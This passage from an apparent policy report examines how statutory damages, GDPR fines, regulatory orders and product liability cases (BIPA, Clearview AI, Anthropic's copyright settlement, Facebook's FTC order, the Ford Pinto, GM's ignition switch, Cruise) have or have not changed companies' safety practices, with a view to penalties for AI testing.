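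White Castle settled for $968 per employee, or $9.4 million according to Biometric Update's *Illinois heads off accrual precedent for biometric data privacy damages*. This was less than 0.1% of the sum it had warned about.

Economists at the litigation consultancy Edgeworth collected more than 100 settlements for Bloomberg Law's *Analyzing Biometric Data Privacy Class Action Settlements* (2024). The median settlement was $900 per person in workplace cases and $207 in consumer cases. The median class had 777 members in workplace cases and 63,450 in consumer cases, so each person seems to get less in larger classes. At these medians, a typical workplace case would cost around $700,000 and a typical consumer case around $13 million.

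After *Cothron*, the average workplace settlement rose only 25%, from $838 to $1,049 per person, even though the ruling had multiplied many employers' theoretical exposure by several hundred. Lawyers for defendants complain that plaintiffs used the threat of "annihilative damages" to inflate their demands (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*), but the threat seems to have raised settlements only a little. Both sides probably expected a judge to cut any ruinous award, and an employer can't pay more than it has.

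The limit on damages had a much larger effect on the number of suits. Maatman and Riley's law firm, Duane Morris, counted 427 filings in 2024 and 150 in 2025, a 65% fall. Legal Newsline (2026) used the firm's figures to report that settlements fell from about $206 million to $136.6 million. The firm has an interest in presenting the reform as a success and the remaining risk as serious. Lawyers interviewed for Lexology's *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (2025) thought other factors had also contributed to the fall.

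One award per person is still a heavy penalty if the class is big enough. In August 2026 a federal judge let a class action against Union Pacific proceed on behalf of potentially more than 22,000 truck drivers (Bilyk, 2026, *Judge clears tracks for trucker class action against Union Pacific*). At the statutory rates, they could claim between $22 million and $110 million. A suit against Apple over face scans could be worth up to $32.5 billion (Young, 2026, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*). That equals $5,000 each for 6.5 million people.

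### Consent forms, missing features and safer systems

Companies changed their behaviour in Illinois, though the evidence consists of individual cases. White Castle obtained Cothron's consent in the year she sued. Sony doesn't sell its robot dog, Aibo, in the state because the dog recognises faces. In 2018, Google left Illinois users out of a popular feature that matched selfies with museum portraits. Facebook, which had agreed to pay $650 million to Illinois users, announced in November 2021 that it would switch off face recognition in photos everywhere and delete the face data of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the lawsuit was probably one reason among several.

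Critics consider such withdrawals harmful. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, complains in *Updates to Illinois biometric privacy law too small a step* (2024) that companies limited their offerings in Illinois or left the state, but it doesn't say how many did. Whether a withdrawal is a loss also depends on the product. A database of a billion faces is a target for theft, whereas few people would consider a robot dog that recognizes its owner a threat to privacy.

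None of this required anyone to make a system safer, since a signed form doesn't make a fingerprint reader more accurate or its database harder to break into. BIPA does contain a safety duty. Under the text in Justia's *2022 Illinois Compiled Statutes* (2022), companies must protect biometric data with the reasonable care customary in their industry, and at least as well as they protect their other sensitive information. But the three cases in the April 2026 appeal concerned retention policies, consent and disclosure, which Maatman and colleagues describe as typical claims.

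Class lawyers have good reason to prefer claims about missing forms, because an employer with 1,000 workers that lacks the form for one usually lacks it for all of them, whereas a claim about poor security needs experts to say what reasonable care would have been. Some employers may have become safer indirectly, by deleting old fingerprints or going back to plastic badges, but for most the cheapest response would have been to start using the form.

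A legislature could instead set fixed damages for using a tool that has not passed a specified test. Suppose a statute gave $100 to every applicant scored by such a hiring tool. The retail chain has 10,000 applicants a year, so it would owe $1 million for a year's applicants, and a $139,000 test would be worth buying if the chance of having to pay were above 14%. Lawyers could prove this violation as easily as they can prove that a form is missing, but the rule would improve safety only as much as the test did.

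### Receipts, robocalls and stolen data

A federal law of 2003 is closer to that model. It forbids shops to print the expiry date or more than the last five digits of a card number on a customer's receipt, and sets damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. A shop can test its compliance by printing one receipt, and the rule removes an opportunity for fraud. Full card numbers have largely disappeared from receipts, but the law was not the only cause, because the card companies were demanding the same change. Lawyers then sued hundreds of shops that had shortened the number but still printed the expiry date. In 2008 Congress cancelled liability for those past mistakes because it found that shortening the number was enough to prevent the fraud.

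Illinois and Congress made similar corrections to their laws after courts applied a fixed sum to conduct that did little harm. A legislature writing a penalty for violations of AI testing rules would run the same risk if, for example, it required both an audit and a particular format for reporting it.

The federal law on robocalls sets damages at $500 for each illegal call, and up to $1,500 if the caller acted knowingly. Americans still receive billions of robocalls a month. Many come from fraudsters abroad who can't be found or made to pay, while class actions mostly reach identifiable businesses with money.

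California's damages for data breaches reward safety investment the most. Consumers can each claim between $100 and $750, or slightly more since an inflation adjustment in 2025, if thieves take certain unencrypted personal data because a company failed to maintain reasonable security. With 500,000 Californian customers, the retail chain would face at least $50 million in damages. It can avoid them by encrypting the data, preventing the breach, or showing that its security was reasonable, all of which require actual protection. But the chain owes nothing until someone steals the data, so the penalty is as uncertain as a breach.

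### Limits on who can sue and how much they can win

The US Supreme Court restricted these suits in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold lenders software that warned them if a customer might be on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The software compared only first and last names, ignoring dates of birth. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report carried this warning.

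Ramirez sued TransUnion on behalf of 8,185 people with the same false alert in their files, and a jury awarded each of them about $984 in statutory damages and $6,353 in punitive damages, or $60 million altogether. The Supreme Court held that only people with a concrete injury can sue in federal court. That included the 1,853 class members about whom TransUnion had sent misleading reports to businesses, but not the other 6,332, whose files no business had seen during the period in question.

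This removed 77% of the class from the main claim. The four dissenting judges thought Congress could let all of them sue. Under the decision, an AI deployer may owe no damages in federal court for a false score until someone acts on it, even if the same careless design produced every score. State courts need not follow the rule, and *Rosenbach* still applies in Illinois.

The case also offers some evidence of how large a penalty must be to change a company's behavior. In an earlier suit over the same product, a woman won $50,000 in compensation and, after a judge's reduction, $100,000 in punitive damages. An appeals court upheld that result in 2010. Justice Clarence Thomas noted in his *Ramirez* dissent that TransUnion still did not compare birth dates afterwards. Comparing them is a very cheap software fix, but paying $150,000 to one customer was apparently not enough to make the company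 do it.

The Constitution's guarantee of due process sets a second limit. In 1919, the Supreme Court held that statutory damages are unconstitutional only if they are "wholly disproportioned to the offense", and upheld a $75 penalty for overcharging a railway passenger by 66 cents. That penalty was more than a hundred times the harm, while the Court now usually allows punitive damages of at most nine times the harm.

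Judges have recently applied the 1919 test to the total award as well as to the damages for each violation. A company that made more than three million robocalls to promote a film faced $1.6 billion in damages at $500 a call. In 2019 a federal appeals court approved a reduction to $10 a call, or $32 million. In 2022 another appeals court told a trial judge to reconsider a $925 million award against the marketing company ViSalus for about 1.85 million calls.

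When judges reduce very large damages totals, they prevent absurd results but weaken the link between the number of victims and the penalty. A company that expects a judge to cut the total to a tolerable amount has less to lose from doubling the number of people it affects. This matters more for AI systems, which often reach millions of people at almost no extra cost, than for a single shop that prints faulty receipts. A lower sum per person, set in advance, would keep the total proportionate while still raising the penalty for each additional victim.

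### Clearview AI in Illinois and Europe

Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces. It copied photographs from public websites, turned them into numerical descriptions of each face, and lets customers upload a picture to identify the person in it. The company has been penalised for doing this without consent, through class actions in the United States and by regulators in Europe.

Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France demanded another €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not obeyed its first order, and the Netherlands fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the European Union and argued that European data law didn't apply to it. When the Dutch regulator announced its fine, it said the earlier ones didn't seem to have changed the company's conduct. If a regulator can't collect a fine, the expected penalty is close to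 zero, however large the fine is.

Clearview could not escape American courts in the same way, but it had little money. If one million Illinois residents were in its database, the minimum damages of $1,000 each would total $1 billion, but the company was worth only about $225 million in January 2024. A retired judge who mediated the case attested that it couldn't pay a judgment even in the tens of millions. The class lawyers therefore accepted a 23% stake, worth about $51.75 million. The class would be paid when the company went public or was sold, or it could instead demand 17% of revenue over a set period. Schaack (2025), in *Injury Equity*, describes this "future stakes settlement" as a new way to recover from companies that are effectively judgment-proof.

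Giving up a stake is a real loss for the founders because it also takes part of what the company earns later, whereas a cash judgment can take no more than the company has. If Clearview grew to be worth $1 billion, the class's share would be $230 million before dilution by new investors. But the founders would keep 77 cents of every additional dollar of value, whether it came from better safeguards or more intrusive searches. Public Citizen, the advocacy group that represented two objectors, argued that the deal made victims endorse the activity they had sued over.

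The Seventh Circuit cancelled approval of the settlement in July 2026 because nobody had negotiated solely for class members outside Illinois, California, New York and Virginia. Those members would have received one share each, compared with ten for members in Illinois and five for those in the other three states. Writing for the court in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, Judge Hamilton (2026) found nothing inherently wrong with payment in equity or with letting the business continue, so the parties can propose another settlement.

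The clearest change in Clearview's conduct came from a separate case that involved no payment to a class. In 2022 it settled with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and a court permanently barred it from giving private customers access to its database unless it complied with BIPA. Its customers are now government agencies and their contractors. It has also let residents of some other states opt out, or stopped doing business there, when new biometric laws required it. A company that can't afford a penalty can still obey a court order, provided the court has power over it.

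### The price of a pirated book

In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. In June that year Judge William Alsup ruled that training an AI model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library from pirated ones.

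US copyright law sets statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The class action against Anthropic covered about 482,000 works, so the company could have owed from $362 million to $72 billion. Anthropic settled for about $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees.

If a developer can buy and scan a printed book for $20, and pirating it costs $3,100 when the owner sues, buying is cheaper once the chance of paying exceeds about 0.6%. But the $1.5 billion settlement averaged only about $214 across all seven million copies, because many were duplicates or books whose copyright nobody had registered in time. At that price, buying is cheaper only if the chance of paying exceeds about 9%. After the settlement, other developers may well estimate the chance at more than 9%.

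Anthropic had started buying and scanning printed books before the authors sued in August 2024, so the settlement didn't cause that change. The settlement also concerned how a developer obtains its data, not how well it tests its models. It does show that a sum per work can add up to an amount that matters to a leading AI company when the violations are easy to count, but few harms from AI systems can be counted from a list, as the books were.

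### Deterrence and windfalls

The Illinois Supreme Court's main argument for class actions was that nobody else would enforce BIPA, since the law gives no role to a regulator. Texas has a similar biometric law that only its attorney general can enforce. The attorney general first sued under it in 2022, in a case against Meta, seven years after Illinois users had sued the same company. But Texas eventually obtained $1.4 billion, more than twice the Illinois settlement.

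Industry groups object that lawyers gain the most from these cases. In the eight consumer settlements Harger studied, each law firm received an average of $11.5 million per case and each individual $506. But a firm that represents thousands of people would earn more than any one of them even if it charged very little, so the gap supports the objection less than it seems to. Who receives the money also matters little for deterrence, although there were signs in the Bonn experiment that people take more care when they must pay their victims.

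Plaintiffs' lawyers seem to choose which violations to pursue more by the damages on offer than by the danger to the public. After Illinois reduced its damages, many turned to a 1967 California wiretapping law that offers $5,000 per violation, and used it against ordinary tracking code on websites. According to Maatman and Riley, some send out form letters in bulk, hoping for a quick settlement. A company that receives one may find it cheaper to pay than to examine its website. A legislature that wants these lawyers to enforce AI testing would therefore have to offer damages for testing violations.

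### Arbitration clauses

Many companies can block class actions through their contracts. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator, usually one customer at a time. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over $30.22 in sales tax, the US Supreme Court held that states can't refuse to enforce such clauses merely because they rule out class actions. In 2018 the Court allowed employers to use such clauses too.

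Few people bring a claim of that size on their own. A 2015 study by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found about 600 arbitration cases a year in the six financial markets it examined. Class settlements over consumer finance covered about 32 million people a year. The study counted claims and payments, and didn't test whether companies with arbitration clauses treated their customers worse. In theory these companies should take less care, because the clause lowers their chance of paying for a small harm almost to zero.

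Lawyers have responded with mass arbitration, filing thousands of nearly identical claims at once. Privacy World's *2025 year in review biometric privacy litigation* (2025) describes BIPA as a powerful tool for mass arbitration. The company often has to pay a fee for each case before an arbitrator hears any, so the fees become a penalty. When about 50,000 people filed BIPA claims against Samsung, the arbitration body billed the company more than $4 million in initial fees. Samsung refused to pay, and in 2024 the Seventh Circuit declined to order it to.

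The retail chain could put an arbitration clause in its chatbot's terms of use and in its online job application. It would then face little risk of a class action over either system, and the fixed sum per person would deter it only if lawyers could sign up thousands of applicants to bring arbitration claims. A regulator or attorney general could still seek a civil penalty, because neither is a party to the contract.

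## Data protection fines and data breach rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. European data protection authorities enforce it, and arbitration clauses don't bind them. Like the GDPR, the AI Act caps fines by turnover, so the GDPR's record gives some idea of how AI fines may work in practice.

### How authorities set a fine

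The GDPR caps fines at two levels. A company that breaks its basic principles or violates people's rights over their data can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The cap is half as high for most organisational duties, such as securing data, reporting breaches and assessing high-risk uses of data before they begin. This assessment is the GDPR's nearest equivalent to pre-deployment testing. The retail chain, with €2 billion in sales, would risk a fine of up to €40 million for skipping it and up to €80 million for scoring applicants without a lawful basis.

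When setting a fine within the caps, the authority considers how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and what the company did to limit the damage. The authority must also show fault. Under draft guidelines described in the European Data Protection Board's *EDPB harmonises fining methodology and adopts final DSA-GDPR guidelines*, a company gets no fine if it broke the law neither intentionally nor negligently. A minor violation generally leads to a reprimand, and anything worse carries a strong presumption in favour of a fine.

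The need to show fault has already led a court to overturn one of the largest fines. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 over its targeted advertising. The court annulled the fine in March 2026 and told the CNPD to reassess the case, according to Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026). The CNPD (2026) stressed that the court had upheld nearly all its findings about Amazon's conduct and that Amazon had already obeyed its order to change its practices. The order therefore worked without Amazon losing the €746 million, though the threat of the fine may have helped.

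Each EU country has its own data protection authority, and a company that operates in several countries deals mainly with the authority where it has its European headquarters. For Meta, Google and TikTok, this is the Irish authority. The other authorities can object to a draft decision, and the European Data Protection Board settles any dispute. In 2023 the board made the Irish authority fine Meta for sending data to the United States, although the Irish authority had not proposed a fine. The fine was the largest under the GDPR so far.

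### Billions imposed, millions collected

CMS, a law firm that tracks published fines, counts 2,685 fines worth €6.11 billion up to March 2026 in its *Numbers and Figures* (2026). DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) gives a higher total of €7.1 billion, but that still included Amazon's fine. Most fines never appear in such databases. The authorities imposed 2,161 fines worth €1.145 billion in 2025, according to GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025*, while CMS added only 440 in roughly the same period. Fines that other companies never hear about can't influence them in the way that American paper mills were influenced when they cut their pollution after seeing a neighbour fined.

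| Company | Authority and year | Fine | Main issue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Ireland, 2023 | €1.2 billion | Sending data to the United States | Under appeal |
| Amazon | Luxembourg, 2021 | €746 million | Targeted advertising | Annulled, March 2026 |
| TikTok | Ireland, 2025 | €530 million | Sending data to China | Under appeal |
| Meta (Instagram) | Ireland, 2022 | €405 million | Children's data | Under appeal |
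| Google | Ireland, 2026 | €403 million | Location data | Imposed in September |
| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | Ireland, 2022 | €390 million | Legal basis for advertising | Under appeal |

The statuses of the older Irish fines come from the Data Protection Commission's list, *Fines*, last updated in April 2026. By then the regulator had imposed €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. Most of the money collected came from a single €17 million fine on Meta. Since then, the €403 million fine on Google (Fortune, *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations*, 2026) and an €11 million fine on Tinder's operator (European Data Protection Board, *Irish Data Protection Commission fines MTCH EUR 11 million*) have raised the total imposed to at least €4.45 billion.

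Irish law explains most of the gap. A fine isn't payable until a court confirms it, and the regulator can't collect while an appeal is pending. The regulator imposed €652 million in fines in 2024 and had received €582,500 of that by January 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). WhatsApp's €225 million fine of August 2021 was still under appeal in April 2026. If a company can earn 5% a year on the money and owes no interest, paying €225 million five years late is equivalent to paying about €176 million on time. An appeal may also succeed, so large companies have good reason to bring one. Smaller organisations, such as councils, schools and a credit union, have mostly paid.

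The Irish fine most relevant to testing came more than six years after the breach. In September 2018, attackers exploited a combination of bugs in a Facebook feature that let users see their profile as others saw it, and gained access to about 29 million accounts. A thorough test might have found the flaw before release. The Irish regulator fined Meta €251 million, nearly all of it for failing to build data protection into the design, and Meta appealed. With delays this long, few managers who approve a product without enough testing will still be in the same job when the company is fined.

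### What companies did when the law arrived

Many companies responded to the GDPR long before regulators imposed the largest fines. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, compared European and American firms' use of a large cloud-computing provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and did 15% less processing. The storage gap, which had been half as large in the first year, was widest among manufacturers, at 40%, perhaps because data matters less to them than to software companies.

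These figures are relative, so the European firms may simply have added data more slowly. The comparison also leaves out multinationals, including the companies in the table above. US government grants supported one of the researchers, and another worked at Microsoft, which sells cloud services.

Demirer and colleagues ended their main analysis in March 2020, before any of the fines in the table. The firms were therefore responding to the law's requirements, the prospect of fines and perhaps the early, mostly small ones. For a typical firm, the expected fine was tiny. If the €1.145 billion imposed in 2025 were divided equally among the more than 20 million firms that the GDPR affects, each would owe about €57. Yet in the surveys that Demirer and colleagues cite, the average cost of compliance ranged from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest. Those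 surveys probably overstate what the smallest firms spend, and a company like Meta can expect much more than €57 in fines. Even so, many firms seem to have done far more than the expected fine would justify, whether from a sense of duty, pressure from customers or an exaggerated fear of the 4% cap.

Storing less data makes a breach less harmful because there is less to steal. Like the Cessna owners who flew less, these firms reduced risk by doing less of the risky activity, which requires no testing.

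### Breaches and share prices

There is some evidence that the GDPR also improved security. In *Regulating Data* (2024), Fabio Motoki and Jedson Pinto studied 1,013 American companies, some of which had to comply with the GDPR because they handled Europeans' data. According to the University of East Anglia, where Motoki teaches, these companies invested more in data protection than the others and became less likely to report a breach. This amounted to about 10 fewer breaches a year, mainly through a drop in those caused by hacking and malware. The university's announcement mentions no outside funding.

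The comparison group was healthcare, banking and insurance companies, which already had to follow stricter data rules. Hackers may have shifted their attacks to hospitals and banks after 2018 for reasons unrelated to the GDPR. That would make the other companies look safer by comparison even if their own security had not improved.

Motoki and Pinto also examined how investors reacted to 62 breaches. After the GDPR took effect, an exposed company's shares fell by up to 5.3% more than those of other companies in the five days around the announcement of a breach. For a company worth $10 billion, that is an extra loss of $530 million, more than almost any GDPR fine. But 5.3% is their largest estimate, and with only 62 breaches, a few bad cases could strongly affect the average.

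Investors also expected the GDPR to be expensive. The exposed companies lost between 0.6% and 1.1% of their market value, or $42 billion to $76 billion, in the week the law became enforceable. Motoki and Pinto estimate that the avoided breaches would have cost companies between $205 million and $561 million a year. Saving the higher amount every year forever would be worth only about $11 billion today at a 5% discount rate. This leaves out the benefit to people whose data stayed private, which is much harder to value.

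Announcements of fines seem to have a smaller and shorter effect. *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, by Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues, analyses 25 announcements from 2019, most involving European companies. Share prices fell by almost 1% on average over four days, but the loss had disappeared by the tenth day. The average fine was only about 0.15% of the company's annual revenue. Ford and colleagues conclude that the damage to a company's value far exceeds the fine and should encourage companies to invest in security.

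That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Ford and colleagues tried ten time windows and based their further analysis on the one with the largest fall in market value. They also found no clear link between how large the fine was and how much value the company lost. BNP Paribas lost nearly €1 billion in market value after a fine of €2,000, a drop of 1.5% that almost certainly had other causes. Managers would have a reason to spend more on security if the fall lasted, but they can ignore it if it reverses within two weeks.

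Companies also learned that announced fines can shrink. Ford and colleagues list four large fines that companies contested. Google's parent company lost its appeal over a €50 million fine, but the other three companies got reductions of between 81% and 91%. British Airways, for example, had faced a fine of more than £180 million, which was reduced to £20 million.

### Strict authorities and cookie fines

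If fines change behaviour, companies should respond more in countries with stricter authorities. Demirer and colleagues found that data storage fell by about six percentage points more under the stricter half of regulators, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their measure of strictness was also weak, because it relied on how strict firms considered their regulator in a 2008 survey, a decade before the GDPR applied.

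In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 popular websites and counted the outside technology companies each one used, for instance to track visitors. The number fell by 15% for European visitors in the week after the GDPR took effect, but overall it had recovered by the end of 2018. Only the use of advertising companies, which regulators were watching most closely, stayed lower. Site owners may have become less cautious when few fines followed, or they may have found lawful ways to use the same services again.

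A French case shows a fine and an order working together. In January 2022 the French regulator, the CNIL, announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook, because refusing cookies on their sites took more clicks than accepting them. It acted under separate French rules on cookies, so it didn't have to wait for the Irish regulator. It also ordered the companies to fix the problem within three months or pay €100,000 for each day of delay. Google began adding a "Reject all" button that April. The CNIL could check compliance by visiting the websites, but it can't check the accuracy of a hiring tool that way.

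CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a discussion paper for an academic event, explains why it is so difficult to generalise from such cases. Many companies outside Europe also follow the GDPR, so researchers struggle to find an unaffected comparison group. Researchers also often can't separate the law's effects from the effects of what large companies do in its name, and one study the paper mentions was actually based on what Google's app store did. Fines influence companies gradually, and most research covers online advertising, where the GDPR matters more than in the rest of the economy.

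The CNIL also argues that critics can't complain about both high compliance costs and weak enforcement in the same country. But both can be true if cautious companies spend heavily while others ignore the law and rarely get caught. As a regulator, the CNIL has an interest in how people judge the GDPR, though the difficulties it lists apply equally to studies that make the law look good.

### Telling customers about a breach

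American states began requiring companies to tell people about stolen data long before the GDPR did. The requirement works partly as a penalty, since the company has to publicise its own failure. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to compare identity theft before and after states adopted these laws. The laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%.

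Breach notification laws may reduce fraud without doing much to improve companies' security. People who learn that a thief has their card number can cancel the card, which prevents fraud even if the company's security has not improved. Ford and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Murciano-Goroff that examined security more directly, by checking how up to date Californian companies' web server software was. The software was at most 2.8% newer after the state's notification law.

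Notification also tells victims that they may have a reason to sue. In *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014), Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti found that the odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times higher when people had lost money, and about six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring. Companies that offer monitoring may differ in other ways, but if the offer itself prevents lawsuits, the threat of a lawsuit gives companies less reason to spend on security, because paying for monitoring after a breach could be cheaper than doing more to prevent one. California's fixed damages for breaches make lawsuits harder to avoid this way, because victims there don't have to prove a financial loss.

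For most companies, a breach has not cost enough to justify a large security budget. Romanosky estimated in 2016 that a typical cyber incident cost a company less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its annual revenue. If a company has a 10% chance of such an incident each year, a measure that halves the risk is worth at most $10,000 a year to it. Richardson, Smith and Watson concluded in 2019 that companies were unlikely to invest more unless breaches became much more expensive or regulators forced them to. There is less evidence on whether lawsuits raise security spending. Motoki and Pinto's results suggest that the GDPR raised it, but that law combines fines with specific security duties, and their study can't separate the effects of the two.

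### The $5 billion order against Facebook

The FTC combined a fine with required internal controls when it penalised Facebook in 2019. In a 2012 settlement, Facebook had promised not to mislead users about their privacy but had paid no money. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can seek penalties when a company violates an existing order. It accused Facebook of violating the 2012 settlement, partly by letting apps collect data about users' friends, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. The FTC calculated that this was about 9% of the company's 2018 revenue, more than twice the GDPR's maximum percentage.

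The new order lasts 20 years. Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and record how it will limit them. An independent assessor checks the company's privacy programme every two years, and a committee of independent directors oversees it. Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify that the company is complying, and can face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. The duty to review products before launch resembles a conduct-based rule requiring tests before deployment.

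Facebook's shares rose by nearly 2% on the day newspapers reported the size of the fine. Investors had expected a large penalty and may have been relieved that the order left the advertising business intact. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it let Facebook decide how much privacy its users should have.

The required controls appear to have cost the company more than the fine. Meta, formerly Facebook, said in January 2025 that it had spent over $8 billion on privacy since 2019, and that its staff working mainly on privacy had grown from a few hundred to more than 3,000. Meta chose what to include in the $8 billion, and the GDPR would have required some of the spending anyway.

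It is less clear whether users' data became safer. In 2023 the FTC said the independent assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the programme that posed substantial risks to the public. The FTC proposed tighter restrictions, including a ban on profiting from minors' data, which Meta called a political stunt. No similar company faced the same pressures without such an order, so nobody can say how many privacy failures the reviews prevented.

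Meta has also found a cheaper way to carry out the reviews. In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire, and in most cases an AI system would decide immediately whether they could launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex ones.

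## Product liability cases, from cars to chatbots

Lawsuits over dangerous products often bring out a company's internal documents, so outsiders can compare what it knew with what it later paid and changed. Statistical studies of liability can't offer that much detail. But a single case can't show what the company would have done without the lawsuit. By the time it pays, it has usually also faced bad publicity, a regulator and nervous customers, so the payment may not have caused the safety measures that followed. The famous cases are also unusual, since most claims are settled quietly.

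### The Ford Pinto

In 1972 a new Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The fuel tank ruptured and the car caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and badly burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Ford had crash-tested prototypes before it sold the Pinto, and the tank had failed when a barrier struck the rear at 21 miles an hour. A California appeals court that reviewed the case in 1981 put the cost of a much safer design at $15.30 per car.

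In February 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million. With the award to Gray's family, Ford owed about $6.6 million. Spending $15.30 on each of the 1.5 million cars it later recalled would have cost about $23 million, so it would have taken four such cases to make the safer design cheaper. Ford eventually faced dozens of suits over Pinto fires, but its managers had little reason to expect awards this large when they approved the design around 1970.

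*The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, corrects the popular story in which Ford calculated that paying for burned customers would be cheaper than an $11 repair to the Pinto. In its memo about an $11 improvement, Ford was arguing to the federal safety regulator against a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. The memo didn't concern rear-end collisions, and it covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks, not just Pintos. Ford compared a cost of $137.5 million with a benefit of $49.5 million, mostly from preventing 180 deaths. The value of $200,000 per life came from the regulator. The trial judge didn't let Grimshaw's lawyers use the memo to argue for punitive damages.

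Schwartz also found that the car was less deadly than its reputation suggested. A 1977 magazine article had estimated at least 500 deaths from Pinto fires, while the regulator counted 27. The Pinto's overall death rate was about average for a small car, though its record on fires after rear-end collisions was somewhat worse than average. Ford had still passed over cheap improvements to a fuel tank that failed the company's own tests. But the myth may also do harm if companies learn from it never to write down what a safety measure costs, a lesson that Viscusi's mock jurors would have reinforced.

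The timing suggests that the jury's verdict did little to prompt the repairs. Ford had changed the 1977 model before the verdict to meet a new federal standard for rear-end collisions. In May 1978 the regulator made an initial finding that older Pintos were defective. Ford announced the recall in June, four months after the verdict but only a month after the finding.

### The General Motors ignition switch

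In the early 2000s General Motors (GM) began fitting small cars such as the Chevrolet Cobalt with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine while the car was moving, and the airbags then might not inflate in a crash. GM's engineers knew about the stalling before the Cobalt went on sale. In 2005 they considered a better switch but rejected it as too expensive, though it would have added about 90 cents per car. According to an investigation GM later commissioned from the lawyer Anton Valukas, staff treated stalling as an inconvenience and failed for years to connect it with the airbags.

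A private lawsuit uncovered the defect. Brooke Melton died in a Cobalt in 2010, and an engineer working for her parents' lawyer found that GM had quietly strengthened the switch in later cars without changing the part number. The federal regulator had twice considered investigating and decided against it. GM began its recall in February 2014 and extended it to 2.6 million cars.

| Route | Year | Amount |
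|---|---|---|
| Regulatory fine for reporting the defect late | 2014 | $35 million |
| Compensation fund for 124 deaths and 275 injuries | 2014–15 | about $595 million |
| Criminal settlement with federal prosecutors | 2015 | $900 million |
| Settlement with other injured people and with shareholders | 2015 | $575 million |
| Settlement with state attorneys general | 2017 | $120 million |
| Settlement with owners over their cars' lost value | 2020 | $120 million |

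GM's fine was the highest the law allowed, and equaled about two hours of the company's sales. Congress tripled the cap on such fines in 2015. The criminal settlement was 26 times as large as the fine because prosecutors accused GM of deceiving its regulator and customers, and the cap didn't apply to those charges.

Even the capped fine was large compared with the cost of prevention. Fitting the better switch to 2.6 million cars would have cost about $2.3 million, plus about $400,000 for tools. A manager who saw an 8% chance of a $35 million fine would have expected to save money by approving the switch. GM's managers apparently saw almost no chance of a fine, because they didn't think they had a safety problem. A larger cap would have done little to change that belief, but testing what happens to the airbags when the engine stalls might have revealed the problem.

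In 2014, GM dismissed 15 employees, appointed a head of vehicle safety, encouraged staff to report hazards and recalled about 30 million vehicles for all kinds of defects. It did this before the criminal settlement, which added a federal monitor for three years. The threat of prosecution may have influenced GM, but so may the hearings in Congress and a new chief executive.

### Cruise and its permit

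Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, was both a developer and a deployer. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the accident for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day, but they didn't mention it. They played a video instead. According to a law firm that Cruise later hired, a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing the dragging.

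Cruise paid three small fines, mainly for filing incomplete reports. California's utilities commission imposed $112,500, the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million, and federal prosecutors $500,000. They totaled about $2.1 million, less than the pedestrian's settlement, which news reports put at $8 million or more.

Losing its permit cost Cruise far more. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended it three weeks after the accident, and Cruise stopped driverless trips nationwide. It changed the software in 950 cars so they would stay stopped after a similar collision. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

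GM blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension was not the only cause. Taking away a permit has two advantages over a fine. The regulator doesn't have to estimate the harm, and a company with no money can still lose its permit. But the penalty is crude, because it can stop a service that is safer than the human drivers it replaces. It also can't be used against the retail chain, which needs no permit to use a hiring tool.

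### Tesla's Autopilot

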